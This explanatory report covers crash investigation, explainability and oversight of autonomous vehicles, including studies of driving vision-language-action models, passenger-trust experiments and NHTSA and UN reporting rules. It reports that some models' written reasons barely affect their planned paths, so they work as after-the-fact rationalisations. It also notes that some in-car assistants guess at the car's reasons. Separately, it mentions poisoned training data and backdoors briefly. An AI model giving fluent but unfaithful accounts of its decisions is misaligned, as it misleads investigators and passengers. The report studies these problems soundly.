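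To find out why the software waited, the engineer has to run the car's own software on an altered scene, because physics alone can't show this. If the car brakes half a second sooner when the pedestrian's dark coat is changed to a light one, the coat contributed to the delay. The engineer can then test the rain, the street lighting or a parked van in the same way. The results are strong evidence because they come from the system that made the decision, but they cover only the factors that someone thought to test.

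The engineer needs the same software version and all the inputs it used. A recorder that saves camera images might not save the raw lidar data, in which case the simulator has to generate substitute data. Altered images can also mislead the software. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) erased objects from camera images in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, and had to discard edits that left traces of the object, such as the red glow of an erased car's tail lights.

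Some driving software can also respond differently to the same scene each time, so a single replay is weak evidence. If the car brakes in time in 6 of 10 runs with the dark coat and 8 of 10 with the light one, the difference could easily be chance, but the same proportions in 1,000 runs each would be convincing evidence of a real difference.

### Written reasons

Vision-language-action models are neural networks that take camera images and produce both text and a planned path. Such a model might write that the vehicle is slowing because a pedestrian is entering the crossing, and then output a path that slows the vehicle. This explanation is attractive as evidence because a police officer or juror could understand it without training, but it may have had little or no effect on the path.

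One reason a written explanation may be unfaithful is the network's design. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of these models, notes that some produce the text and the path from shared visual features without making the path depend on the text. The text may then be a rationalisation after the fact. The survey adds that long written reasoning is too slow for real-time driving. Developers can train a faster model using written reasons, but the reasons it gives won't necessarily be faithful.

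The training data can cause a similar problem. Recordings of human driving show what drivers did but rarely why, so researchers have to infer the reasons. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) extracts the car's action from a recorded trajectory that runs from 3 seconds before a given moment to 6 seconds after it, then queries several vision-language models about the scene and the action, and selects the most consistent reason. The paper acknowledges that the same motion can have different causes. A driver who slowed near a crossing to read a street sign could therefore be labelled as slowing for a pedestrian. A model trained on this data learns to give the reason that best fits the observed behaviour. That reason will often be correct, but an inspector can't tell from the explanation alone when it isn't.

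### How researchers test faithfulness

An autonomous vehicle can produce a fluent reason and a safe path even if the reason did not lead to the path. Researchers test the connection by changing the reason and checking whether the path changes, or by changing the scene and checking whether both change. They can also check whether the path matches the stated action.

Manalu and colleagues used all of these methods on four models in October 2026. They had each model write its reasoning about a recorded scene. They then edited the text, for example by reversing the stated decision or deleting all of it, and had the model plan again from the same images. They measured the average distance between the original and new paths.

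A model may react to any change in wording, so the researchers also tried a paraphrase and subtracted its effect. If a reversed decision moved the path by 0.8 metres and a paraphrase moved it by 0.2, the change in meaning would account for 0.6 metres. For scale, they measured how far the path moved when the model received blank camera images.

| Model and test data | Text deleted | Decision reversed | Cameras blanked | Stated direction matched the path |
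|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM data | 0.45 m | 0.20 m | 2.37 m | 187 of 202 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV data | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 |
| ORION, DriveLM data | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 2.41 m | Too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV data | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV data | 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 |

For AutoVLA and ORION, the presence of text mattered more than its content. Reversing the decision in ORION's text had no more effect than rewording it. Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5 was the most sensitive to meaning, but reversing the decision still moved its path only about a fifth as much as blanking the cameras.

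The last column comes from a separate comparison. The researchers took scenes in which the model's unedited text specified a move to the left or right, and checked whether the path ended on that side. AutoVLA's text matched its path 93% of the time on the DriveLM data. Alpamayo-1.5's matched 46% of the time, which is about the rate expected by chance.

AutoVLA's text is a good guide to where the car will go but a poor explanation of why it goes there. AutoVLA also receives driving instructions, which may shape both the text and the path. An instruction to turn left, for example, could produce a matching sentence and a matching path without either influencing the other.

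The Alpamayo result may look worse than it is, because a car that moves left around a parked lorry can be back in its lane by the end of the planned path, and on a road that bends right it may finish to the right of where it started. AutoVLA's left and right paths ended about 7 metres apart at the median, which suggests that many were full turns and so easier to match to the stated direction. Even so, Alpamayo-1.5's left and right paths ended only 1 centimetre apart at the median, so an inspector could learn almost nothing from the stated direction about where the path would end.

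In the scene test, the researchers erased an object that the model had given as a reason for its action. They prepared between 104 and 164 such cases for each of three models. The new text no longer cited the erased object, which is encouraging because it means the models were not simply producing stock reasons. But the new path did not always match the manoeuvre that the new text described.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao et al., 2026) tests whether models understand causes. Its 7,285 questions distinguish objects that affect the car now, objects that could soon affect it, and objects that are merely visible. At a green light, for example, the light is a cause of the car's movement, a pedestrian waiting at the kerb could become one, and a parked car on the far side is irrelevant. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% correctly, compared with 45.8% for random guessing. Four models scored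 below chance, partly because the researchers marked any answer they couldn't parse as wrong.

Chembu and colleagues also found almost no correlation between how well a model answered questions and how accurate its paths were (r = −0.1). With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5, so this is weak evidence that the two abilities are unrelated. UniDrive-VLA had the most accurate paths but came seventh on the questions.

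They also replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning in one scene with text calling for quite different behaviour, and the model's path did not change. This seems to conflict with the 0.64 metres that Manalu and colleagues measured, but theirs was an average over 349 driving events, and the effect may well be zero in some scenes. The average is the better guide to the model in general, but an investigator looking into a particular crash would have to run the test on that scene.

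*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a way to locate a break between scene and action. Its system, Pinocchio, checks five links:

- The scene description matches the camera image.
- The justification follows from the scene description.
- The declared action, such as slowing down, agrees with the justification.
- The path carries out the declared action.
- The path also fits any claims about movement in the justification itself.

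A failure at the first link suggests a perception problem, while a failure at the fourth suggests that the planning part of the network did not follow the declared decision. Pinocchio uses the checks as a reward when training models, which should make them more consistent. However, a consistent explanation isn't necessarily faithful. AutoVLA's text usually agreed with its path, but reversing the text barely moved the path, so an inspector would still want to see the editing test.

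These results come from research models and recorded scenes, and commercial robotaxis may do better or worse. Until their makers run similar tests, an investigator should treat a written explanation as a hypothesis to check by replay.

### Why end-to-end networks are harder to explain

An end-to-end system is a single network, so it has no separate planner whose costs an inspector could read, and it may never produce a list of objects. The maker can train the network to output such a list, but the list may influence the driving as little as ORION's text did. A fix is also harder to confirm, because retraining a network to handle one situation can change its behaviour in others. Uber, by contrast, could have removed its one-second delay without changing the rest of the program.

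Japan raised these problems with the UN working group in October 2026. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, its paper describes limited visibility into decisions and difficulty in reproducing behaviour and finding the root cause of an accident. Japan also wrote that end-to-end systems respond flexibly to traffic and depend less on detailed maps, which lowers deployment costs. It proposed that the group identify the issues, discuss whether these systems need their own requirements, and only then consider amendments.

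Another document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs lists gaps in UN Regulation No. 185 for these systems. For example, authorities track approved software with a software identification number, but it is unclear what the number identifies when the maker changes a network's learned values, its training data or the larger model it was built from. If two cars had the same number but different networks, an investigator could replay the crash on the wrong network.

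The document also asks for guidance on systems whose behaviour varies between runs, including the minimum number of simulation runs and how far the results may vary. It argues that simulations should be judged on the whole spread of outcomes, not on a single figure. For track tests, it favours setting limits on safe behaviour and listing forbidden behaviours over requiring the car to repeat the same path. For example, if the car safely passes a cyclist at 1.6 metres in one run and 1.8 metres in another, both runs should be accepted.

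Other gaps concern the network's development. The regulation has no explicit requirements for the quality of training data. It also doesn't address poisoned training data or hidden backdoors, which an attacker could use to make a network misbehave when it encounters a particular pattern. When a network has learned to recognise that it is outside its operational design domain (ODD), the document calls for independent evidence that this recognition works. Otherwise the same software may misinterpret a scene and report that everything is normal.

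These questions will take years to settle. End-to-end systems are on the agenda for the working group's session in The Hague on 7–11 December 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A separate UN group on AI has drafted a catalogue of risks that includes "blackbox behaviour", according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the drafts. The group has until June 2027 to submit a formal document, which is meant to inform regulators and will not bind manufacturers.

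### What standards and research projects recommend

IEEE 7001-2021 is a voluntary standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. Alan Winfield, who had earlier proposed the ethical black box with Marina Jirotka, led the group that wrote it. It sets a separate scale, from level 0 (no transparency) to level 5, for each of five audiences: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, incident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses.

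On the scale for users, a low level means little more than a good manual. At level 3, a user can ask the system why it has just done something and get a brief answer immediately. At level 4, the user can also ask what it would do in a given situation. The scale for investigators covers what data the system records. Separate scales are useful because a car could give its passengers clear explanations yet record almost nothing an investigator could use. A buyer or regulator can use the scales to specify the levels it wants in a new system or to assess an existing one. But the scales grade the kind of information people receive, so a plausible answer that doesn't reflect why the system actually acted could presumably still reach level 3.

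Oxford's Sense-Assess-eXplain project (SAX), which supported the survey by Omeiza and colleagues, took a more technical approach. Its researchers wanted vehicles to sense their surroundings reliably in difficult conditions, assess their own capabilities, and give causal explanations of how they had interpreted a scene. Records of self-assessment would be valuable to an investigator. If a car recorded before a crash that its cameras were performing badly in low sun, the investigator could ask why it kept going at the same speed. Omeiza and colleagues found no explainability standard for autonomous driving when they wrote. They recommended extending existing rules and standards to cover explainability, with explanations suited to each audience.

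AITHENA's recommendations are the most specific. Wijbenga and colleagues want vehicles to log the uncertainty of their perception systems along with explanation data such as saliency maps, for use after incidents, much like data from an event data recorder. They recommend that authorities set minimum explainability requirements for perception, prediction and planning, and they call for standard formats so that regulators can use the same tools on different makers' systems. They also want every deployed AI model to have a model card, a document that describes the model's purpose, training data, performance and known limits.

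Logged uncertainty is probably the most useful of these indicators in a crash investigation. If the car logged 40% confidence that an object was a pedestrian, an inspector can ask why it did not slow down as a precaution. The figure has to be calibrated, meaning that about 40 of every 100 objects with this score are pedestrians, which an authority can test on labelled data. Logged saliency maps deserve less weight unless the method has passed a test like Adebayo's. A model card can show that the maker already knew its detector performed badly in heavy rain, though it can't explain a particular crash.

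One team in the AITHENA report had a vision-language model write a log of its reasoning about possible collisions, and concluded that the log was not a sufficient technical explanation of the model's decision. According to the report, a car that behaves in a comprehensible, human-like way may not need to give explicit explanations. An explanation helps more when the people on board cannot see the cause, for instance when the car slows because it has received a radio message about a hidden road user.

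### Should regulators require explanations?

The UN rules do not currently require a vehicle to produce an explanation of its actions. Makers must instead record what the system did and support their safety claims. In March 2026, Japan's representative told the World Forum that the draft rules depended more on safety management than on conventional tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

Supporters of mandatory explanations argue that records and tests leave too much unexplained. An authority can test only a few thousand of the millions of scenes a fleet meets, so when one car fails, the authority needs to know the cause before it can tell which other situations are dangerous. Omeiza and colleagues also link explanation to accountability, since a company can't properly answer for a decision that nobody can explain. Supporters also argue that a maker has little commercial reason to choose an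 inspectable design if opaque ones face the same rules.

Opponents reply that society licenses human drivers without being able to inspect their reasoning, and that people often give sincere but mistaken reasons for what they did. They would rather have regulators judge how a vehicle behaves. A strict requirement could also rule out end-to-end systems, even if those systems proved safer. In the working group's second phase, proposals must be performance-based and technology-neutral, so it would be hard to require a planner trace that only some designs can produce.

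The faithfulness studies raise a more serious objection. A maker could satisfy a general duty to explain by adding a model that writes plausible explanations. These could be worse than no explanation, because investigators who trusted them might stop looking for the real cause.

The Netherlands has suggested regulating the company's processes instead. Its October 2026 proposal for an AI management system would cover data, model development, testing, change control and monitoring, but would not require product-specific AI tests or new approval for each model update. This would help authorities see whether a maker works carefully, but it would not help an investigator much in working out why a careful maker's car hit someone.

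The disagreement depends largely on whether an inspector can verify the explanation. When the software uses a planner trace or rule checker to make its decisions, an inspector can verify the explanation and the maker already has it, so there is a good case for requiring the maker to save and disclose it after a crash. Requiring written reasons from a neural network makes little sense until the maker can show that those reasons influence the driving.

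Regulators could instead require that crashes be replayable, whatever the vehicle's design. The maker would have to keep the exact software version and the inputs it used, and let an independent engineer run altered versions of the scene. This requirement is technology-neutral, because any driving software can be rerun on saved inputs. An authority could test compliance before approval by picking a few ordinary braking events from a test drive and asking the maker to reproduce them, within an agreed margin, over a set number of runs. A maker that couldn't reproduce an ordinary stop would be unlikely to reproduce a fatal crash.

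## What passengers and buyers are shown, and whether it helps

Few passengers or buyers will read a vehicle's log or replay a crash in a simulator. They have to judge the vehicle by what it and its seller show them, including dashboard symbols, screens, spoken explanations, safety ratings and advertisements. Regulators control some of these closely and leave others to the manufacturers.

| Indicator | Who requires or controls it |
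|---|---|
| Signal that the system is driving | UN Regulation No. 157, for automated lane keeping |
| Request to take over | UN Regulation No. 157, which requires a visual signal plus a sound or vibration |
| Way for passengers to ask for a stop | EU Regulation 2022/1426, for fully automated vehicles |
| Picture of what the car perceives and plans | No general rule; makers offer it voluntarily |
| Spoken or written reasons | No general rule; makers offer them voluntarily |
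| External marker lamp | A draft UN regulation, which would leave its use to each country |
| Safety rating for driver assistance | No legal duty; consumer and insurance bodies publish ratings |
| Names and advertising | California law, Britain's Automated Vehicles Act and UN Regulation No. 171, among others |

### Screens, voices and lamps

The signal that the system is driving matters most where a person may have to take over, because if the driver wrongly believes the system is on, nobody is driving the car.

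Many automated vehicles have a screen that shows nearby road users and the planned path. Passengers can compare it with the view through the window. If a cyclist outside is missing from the screen, the car may have failed to detect the cyclist or the display program may have left the cyclist out, and the passenger can't tell which. Omeiza (2022), in *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, notes that such screens don't explain the car's behavior, such as why it stopped or did not change lanes. Adding more detail doesn't always help. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) reviews an earlier experiment which found that showing the car's own planned path raised trust, while showing the predicted paths of other road users increased mental effort.

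Passengers can ask a talking assistant why the car acted as it did, but the assistant may lack the information to answer correctly. Hardin (2026), in *The Agent Is Not Your Driver*, notes that the assistant is usually separate from the driving system. It may only observe the car's behaviour, like a passenger, and guess at the reasons, yet it speaks with the authority of the car. NIO, Mercedes-Benz and MINI already sell cars with animated assistants, mostly for navigation and entertainment, and Hardin expects such assistants to start discussing the driving.

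Building the assistant into the driving system could give it real knowledge of the car's decisions, but a passenger who complained about the car's caution might then persuade it to drive more aggressively. Using one voice for driving and another for entertainment doesn't seem to solve the problem, since an experiment Hardin cites found no significant difference in trust between one voice and two.

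Turquoise external lamps are meant to show people outside the car, such as police officers, that the software is driving. In 2023, California and Nevada gave Mercedes-Benz permission to use them. A UN task force has presented a first draft of a regulation on the lamps. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan wants to finish the draft without delay, while the European Commission and the Netherlands have reservations about the colour.

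Under the draft, the lamps would switch on automatically in countries that require them and stay off in countries that prohibit them. Where the lamps are required, an unlit lamp would therefore mean that a person was driving, but where they are prohibited, an observer could not tell from the lamp whether a person was driving. Like a dashboard light, a lit lamp leaves no record, so an officer would still need the log.

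### Names, advertising and ratings

A product's name can affect how people expect to use it. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, asked more than 2,000 drivers about five driver assistance systems, giving them only the names. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with at most 33% for any other name.

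Since 2023 California has banned carmakers and dealers from naming or advertising driver assistance in a way that would lead a reasonable person to think the car drives itself. They must also give buyers a notice of what the feature can and can't do. In December 2025 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had misled consumers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Tesla changed its marketing, and the department did not go ahead with suspending its sales licence.

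Britain's Act makes it an offence to market a vehicle in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself. It also lets ministers reserve certain terms for authorised vehicles. UN Regulation No. 171, on driver assistance, prohibits makers' information materials from misleading customers about a system's capabilities or level of automation. China's industry ministry told carmakers in April 2025 to stop using terms such as "autonomous driving" to advertise driver assistance.

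These rules can stop a seller from calling driver assistance self-driving, but a buyer can't use them to judge which of two honestly described systems is safer. Ratings help more with this. Euro NCAP, a European consumer testing programme, grades assisted driving partly on whether the car keeps the driver engaged and whether the maker oversells the system. In 2024 the IIHS rated the safeguards against driver inattention in 14 systems and judged 11 poor and one acceptable. Both programmes test cars that consumers can buy, so a robotaxi passenger has no comparable rating and must rely largely on published crash statistics.

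*Autonomous Vehicle Regulation and Trust*, a law article, argues that companies have another reason to promote trust: to avoid regulation of their testing and deployment. It advises the public not to take the industry's appeals for trust at face value and suggests that companies could earn trust by complying with engineering standards.

### Why a rise in trust is not enough

Researchers often ask passengers how much they trust a car with and without explanations. Higher average trust can't show that trust is better calibrated, because calibration depends on how trust compares with the system's actual capability, as *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) emphasises. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes the usual test, which is to vary how trustworthy the system is and measure how much people rely on it.

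In an invented example, passengers rate their trust from 0 to 10 after riding with a driving system that works properly or a faulty one.

| | No explanation | Informative explanation | Explanation that only sounds good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound system | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Faulty system | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Difference | 1 | 5 | 1 |

If the researchers tested only the working system, both kinds of explanation would raise trust by two points and look equally useful. When the system is faulty, the informative explanation makes passengers more cautious, but the explanation that only sounds good makes them trust the faulty car more than they would trust a working car that gave no explanation.

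An assistant that is separate from the driving system but has access to the cameras might correctly announce a pedestrian whom the planner had ignored. The passenger would hear this, relax, and be less ready to press the stop button.

To detect this effect, researchers need a system with real faults, including some that passengers can't easily see. They should also measure what people do, such as whether they take over, because people can report trust in a system and still keep a foot over the brake. They also need more participants, because detecting a two-point change in the difference in trust between sound and faulty systems takes about four times as many people as detecting the same change in average trust, other things being equal.

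### When the explanation is wrong but the driving is sound

*A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) describes an Oxford simulator experiment that varied both how detailed the explanations were and how many mistakes they contained. Each of the 39 participants wore a virtual reality headset and took three rides of about four minutes, in an order that varied between people.

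On one ride the car gave vague explanations, using "vehicle" for a cyclist and "traffic sign" for a red light. On the other two it gave specific explanations, with error rates of 5% and 50%. At 5%, one of 22 explanations was wrong, describing a car as a van. At 50%, 12 of 24 were wrong, with errors such as describing a pedestrian as a cyclist or a green light as switched off. Participants rated their feelings on a seven-point scale and pressed a button whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe.

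| Average | Vague | Specific, 5% wrong | Specific, 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Felt anxious | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Felt like taking over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses per ride | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

Increasing the errors in the explanations from 5% to 50% lowered perceived safety and raised anxiety by about 0.8 standard deviations each, a large effect. Vagueness by itself had little effect. Average perceived safety was almost the same with vague explanations as with specific explanations that had few errors, and the difference was not statistically significant, although the paper's abstract states that vague explanations led to lower feelings of safety. The desire to take over differed significantly only between the vague ride and the ride with 50% errors.

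It is hard to say whether these passengers' trust became better calibrated. The researchers put errors only in the explanations, so the car obeyed the rules and avoided collisions on every ride. Judged by the driving, the passengers on the error-filled ride worried too much, but their worry would be justified in a real car that misidentified half the road users around it.

Vague explanations might also reassure people about a faulty system. One participant in the experiment preferred the general terms because the vehicle seemed to have "a better understanding of the surroundings". But an explanation that uses "vehicle" for both vans and buses would not reveal that the car had confused them. Omeiza and colleagues did not set a definite error rate for the vague ride, so the experiment can't establish how well vague wording hides mistakes.

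Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, showed 232 people short simulated drives online to test the effect of errors in the car's explanations. Each person saw nine situations in three versions. For example, in one version the car correctly reported that it was braking for a pedestrian. In another it reported braking for a cyclist who wasn't there, and in the third it reported merging right for that cyclist when it was actually braking. The driving was the same in all three.

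| Average | Correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

People's confidence in the driving fell by almost half between the first and last columns, although they had watched the same driving. Errors also lowered confidence more when acting on them would have caused a crash, for instance when the car reported a left turn while driving straight and a left turn would have hit someone.

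Participants evidently treated the explanation as evidence about the driving. That is reasonable if the same software produces both, because a car that misdescribes a pedestrian may also mishandle one. If a separate assistant produces the explanation, passengers may distrust a good driving system because the explanation is poor, or trust a bad one because the explanation is fluent. Kaufman and colleagues demonstrated the harm from poor explanations. They did not test fluent explanations of bad driving, and they excluded three situations from the analysis because the car had driven imperfectly. Their sample was also young (average age 23.6) and mostly female.

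### Do correct explanations raise trust?

Even correct explanations don't always raise trust. *Effects of multimodal explanations for autonomous driving on driving performance, cognitive load* (Kaufman, Costa and Kimani, 2024) reports an experiment and follow-up interviews with 41 people. They were learning to drive on a simulated race track by watching an AI coach drive it, so they were more like students than passengers.

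The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups of 10 or 11. One group watched without explanations. Another heard where the car was going, such as towards the left edge of the track. The other two groups also heard why, but one of them saw the ideal path drawn on the track instead of hearing it described.

Trust in autonomous vehicles rose after people watched the coach, but not significantly more in the groups that received explanations. The simplest interpretation is that watching a car drive well raised trust, although people may also have become more comfortable with the simulator. With groups this small, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large effect, about 1.3 standard deviations, so explanations may have had a moderate effect that went undetected. Explanations did help with learning in two of the three groups that received them, which improved their position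 on the track by about 0.3 metres relative to the group without explanations. The third group, which heard both the path and the reasons, did not improve significantly, and its members complained of too much information.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Box to Transparency*, gave 29 people simulated rides with no system information, basic information, or a detailed display of what the car intended to do and why. The detailed display increased perceived usefulness by 28.5%, and people's pupils were 15.3% smaller on average, which the researchers interpret as lower mental effort. They conclude that good displays help to calibrate trust. But the experiment did not vary the car's reliability, so it does not show whether people learned when to distrust the car.

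*Information vs situation* (2025) used a larger sample, 206 people, but showed them only still images with written descriptions. On a motorway, where another car cut in dangerously, people with the detailed display reported slightly more trust than people with the basic one. The effect size was 0.17, meaning that a randomly chosen person from the first group would report more trust than one from the second about 58% of the time, counting ties as half. In a suburb, average trust did not differ significantly, but there was a difference when the car slowed to 20 km/h for no visible reason and the detailed display explained that trees were hiding a school.

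The researchers also asked what people would do, from checking their phones to taking the wheel. The detailed display made no significant difference on the motorway. In the suburb, it made people more willing to leave the car in control, but only during the unexplained slowdown. A good explanation therefore seems most useful when the car does something puzzling, and even then its effect on behaviour may be small.

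### Experiments that vary reliability

A few experiments come closer to testing calibration. *When more is less* (2025) tested an in-car assistant with 48 people in simulated Level 3 driving. The assistant gave each of three groups a different amount of information, and every participant used both a reliable and an unreliable version. The amount of information affected how quickly drivers took over and how smoothly they drove. Participants also rated the reliable assistant as more accurate, which is a basic sign of calibration.

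In a closely related experiment with 53 people, a medium amount of information was associated with higher trust and better awareness of the situation only when the assistant was reliable. This is desirable, because the information didn't raise trust in an unreliable assistant. But the experiment varied the assistant's reliability rather than the quality of the car's driving, so it doesn't show whether a reliable-sounding assistant would make people trust a car that drives badly.

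In *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) set an automated driving system's reliability at 100%, 75% or 50%. People appropriately trusted the system more when it was more reliable, but they were less aware of the situation. They also trusted it more after false alarms than after missed events, although they performed better when it missed events. Even well-calibrated trust can therefore cause trouble at Level 3, because a driver who correctly relies on a good system may be less prepared for its rare failures.

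People can adjust quickly to failures they can see. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) had 40 people drive with a simulated Level 3 system that sometimes swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Participants could watch videos on a tablet while the system drove, and they reported their trust eight times on each drive. Trust fell immediately after a swerve and later recovered fully. Drivers watched the road more during the failure, but only until it ended. They could be regaining trust too easily, since a car that has swerved twice may well swerve again.

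The best evidence that a display can calibrate drivers' trust comes from a 2013 simulator experiment by Helldin and colleagues with 59 drivers. Some of the drivers saw a continuous indication of how uncertain the automated system was. They reported less trust than the others, so a maker that judged displays only by how much they raised trust would have rejected this one. But these drivers took over faster when they needed to, and they could spend more of their time on other tasks without compromising safety.

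None of these experiments tested a fluent, plausible explanation in a car with a hidden driving fault, which is the case regulators should worry about most. Researchers could test it fairly easily in a simulator. They would give half the participants a car that sometimes detects pedestrians too late and the other half a car without that fault, have the same assistant describe both, and measure how quickly people pressed the stop button.

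### What people ask for and what changes their behaviour

In early 2025 the American Automobile Association found that 13% of US drivers would trust riding in a self-driving vehicle, while about six in ten were still afraid to ride in one.

Ho and Goh, in *Trustworthiness of AI for autonomous vehicles*, held focus groups in Singapore with 56 members of the public and nine academics and technology developers. The public wanted the AI to be functional, reliable, helpful, controllable and explainable. They wanted the car to call for medical help in an emergency and to produce an accident report to help settle who was liable. They also wanted human involvement in decisions when an accident was imminent, although a passenger who had been reading would rarely have time to help. The experts added that the car should drive like a person, for example by braking gradually even if it could safely brake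 hard.

People with disabilities may need different indicators. Blind and low-vision people in *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025) described trusting others with their safety as an ordinary part of travelling. Timely explanations and consistent behaviour were important for keeping their trust in a driverless car. Many of them could not use a detailed screen, so a voluntary spoken explanation may be their only account of an unexpected stop.

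People often ask for one thing but change their behaviour in response to another. Many participants in the racing experiment said explanations would make them more comfortable with autonomous vehicles, but the explanations they heard did not significantly change their trust. Drivers took over more often and watched the road more closely after Ebinger and colleagues introduced heavy rain, slight swerves and a financial stake.

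The explanations drivers prefer are not always the ones that help them drive most safely, so a maker that chooses explanations by customer satisfaction may pass over the safest version. *Information vs situation* summarises a 2015 simulator experiment by Koo and colleagues in which drivers preferred messages that gave only the reason for braking, such as an obstacle ahead. They drove most safely when they heard both the car's action and the reason for it, although this combination increased negative feelings. Drivers who heard only the action performed poorly.

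The public's requests for reliability and accident reports are easier to justify than its request for explanations. A passenger can't measure reliability during a ride, but a regulator can require evidence of it. An accident report is useful to the passenger even if it doesn't affect trust, as long as it comes from a protected log rather than an assistant's guess.

### What a consumer can check without an expert

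A buyer can find out whether a system is driver assistance or an automated driving system (ADS), and the conditions in which the maker allows it to be used. The buyer can also look up a rating for driver assistance. A driver can check the status signal before looking away from the road, and treat a takeover request as an instruction even if the assistant has just described the road as clear. A robotaxi passenger can use the stop request and, after an incident, write down the time and any on-screen messages, which would help an investigator find the right log entries.

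Most other evidence takes an expert to interpret. A passenger who received the log might learn that the system was on but could not judge whether it braked too late. Safety cases, planner traces and simulator replays are even harder to understand. Insurers, consumer organisations and lawyers can hire experts to examine this evidence on a consumer's behalf, but only if they have a right to the data.

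Experts could also turn some of this evidence into indicators for the public. A testing body might compare a car's spoken reasons with its logged decisions over several hundred events and publish how often they agreed. It could also test whether the voice assistant reports uncertainty when the driving system is having difficulty. Buyers could use the results to judge whether to trust the car's spoken explanations before relying on them.

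## From single logs to supervision of a whole fleet

A crash log covers one vehicle, but every car in a driverless fleet runs much the same software. If one car makes a mistake at a bus stop, thousands of others may make the same mistake in the same situation. To supervise a fleet, an authority has to recognise such mistakes from scattered events and get the manufacturer to correct them in every car.

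The process usually starts when the maker or an outsider notices an event. The maker's engineers use the logs to find the cause and look for similar events. The maker then reports to the authority, which reviews the report and may ask for more information. If there is a safety defect, the maker recalls the software or restricts where the vehicles drive. A software recall is a formal notice to the authority of a defect and its remedy. The maker can often send the remedy over the air, without bringing any cars to a garage.

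Narrowing a fleet's operational design domain (ODD) can be quicker than repairing its software. In 2026 Waymo recalled software that could let its cars slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. While it developed a permanent remedy, the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, and all affected vehicles had these changes by 20 April, according to NHTSA (2026). A recall report by Waymo (2026) describes a similar response to problems in construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving, decided on a recall on 8 June, began updating the software on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

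None of this involves the authority until someone tells it about the problem, so much depends on which events makers have to report.

### The Standing General Order

The main reporting rule in the United States is the Standing General Order, which NHTSA first issued in 2021. It requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems (ADS) or Level 2 driver assistance. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025.

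The rule covers a crash if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended, so the rule still applies if the system switches off one second before impact. The deadline depends on the harm and the type of system.

| Result of the crash | ADS | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital for treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | 5 days | 5 days |
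| A vehicle towed away | 5 days | No report |
| Other crash with damage above $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, if the automated vehicle was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Damage of $1,000 or less in any other crash | No report | No report |

The five days start when the company receives notice of the crash, which can come from the car, a news story or a customer complaint. The company must report even if it has not verified the facts. If it later learns something materially new about a serious crash, it must update the report by the 15th of the next month. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

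The Order worked as intended after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. The child had run across the street from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed its formal report on 28 January, the last day allowed. According to NHTSA (2026), that report prompted its investigation.

NHTSA publishes the reports as data files, with some parts removed. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a company may claim confidentiality for three fields: the automation system's version, whether the vehicle was within its ODD, and the written narrative. NHTSA keeps properly claimed material confidential until its chief counsel rules on the claim. To protect privacy, it also withholds the last six digits of the vehicle identification number and gives only the month and year of the crash.

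An outside safety researcher would probably want these three fields most. Without them, the researcher might know that a car hit a cyclist in March but not what led up to the collision, whether the car was driving where its maker intended, or whether another crash involved the same software. NHTSA receives the full report, so these redactions limit public scrutiny more than official supervision.

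The Order lasts for three years from April 2025. A law meant to limit federal paperwork also requires NHTSA to get approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget to collect the information. In May, NHTSA asked the office to reinstate an earlier approval for three years (*Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget*, 2026). NHTSA had received 14 comments on a first notice in March and took further comments until 25 June.

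### In-service monitoring under the UN rules

The new UN rules require makers to monitor vehicles in use and report more than crashes. Under this duty, called in-service monitoring and reporting (ISMR), the maker reports individual safety-relevant occurrences and also files periodic reports. In the periodic reports, the maker can describe patterns that no single event reveals, such as a rise in unanswered takeover requests after a software update.

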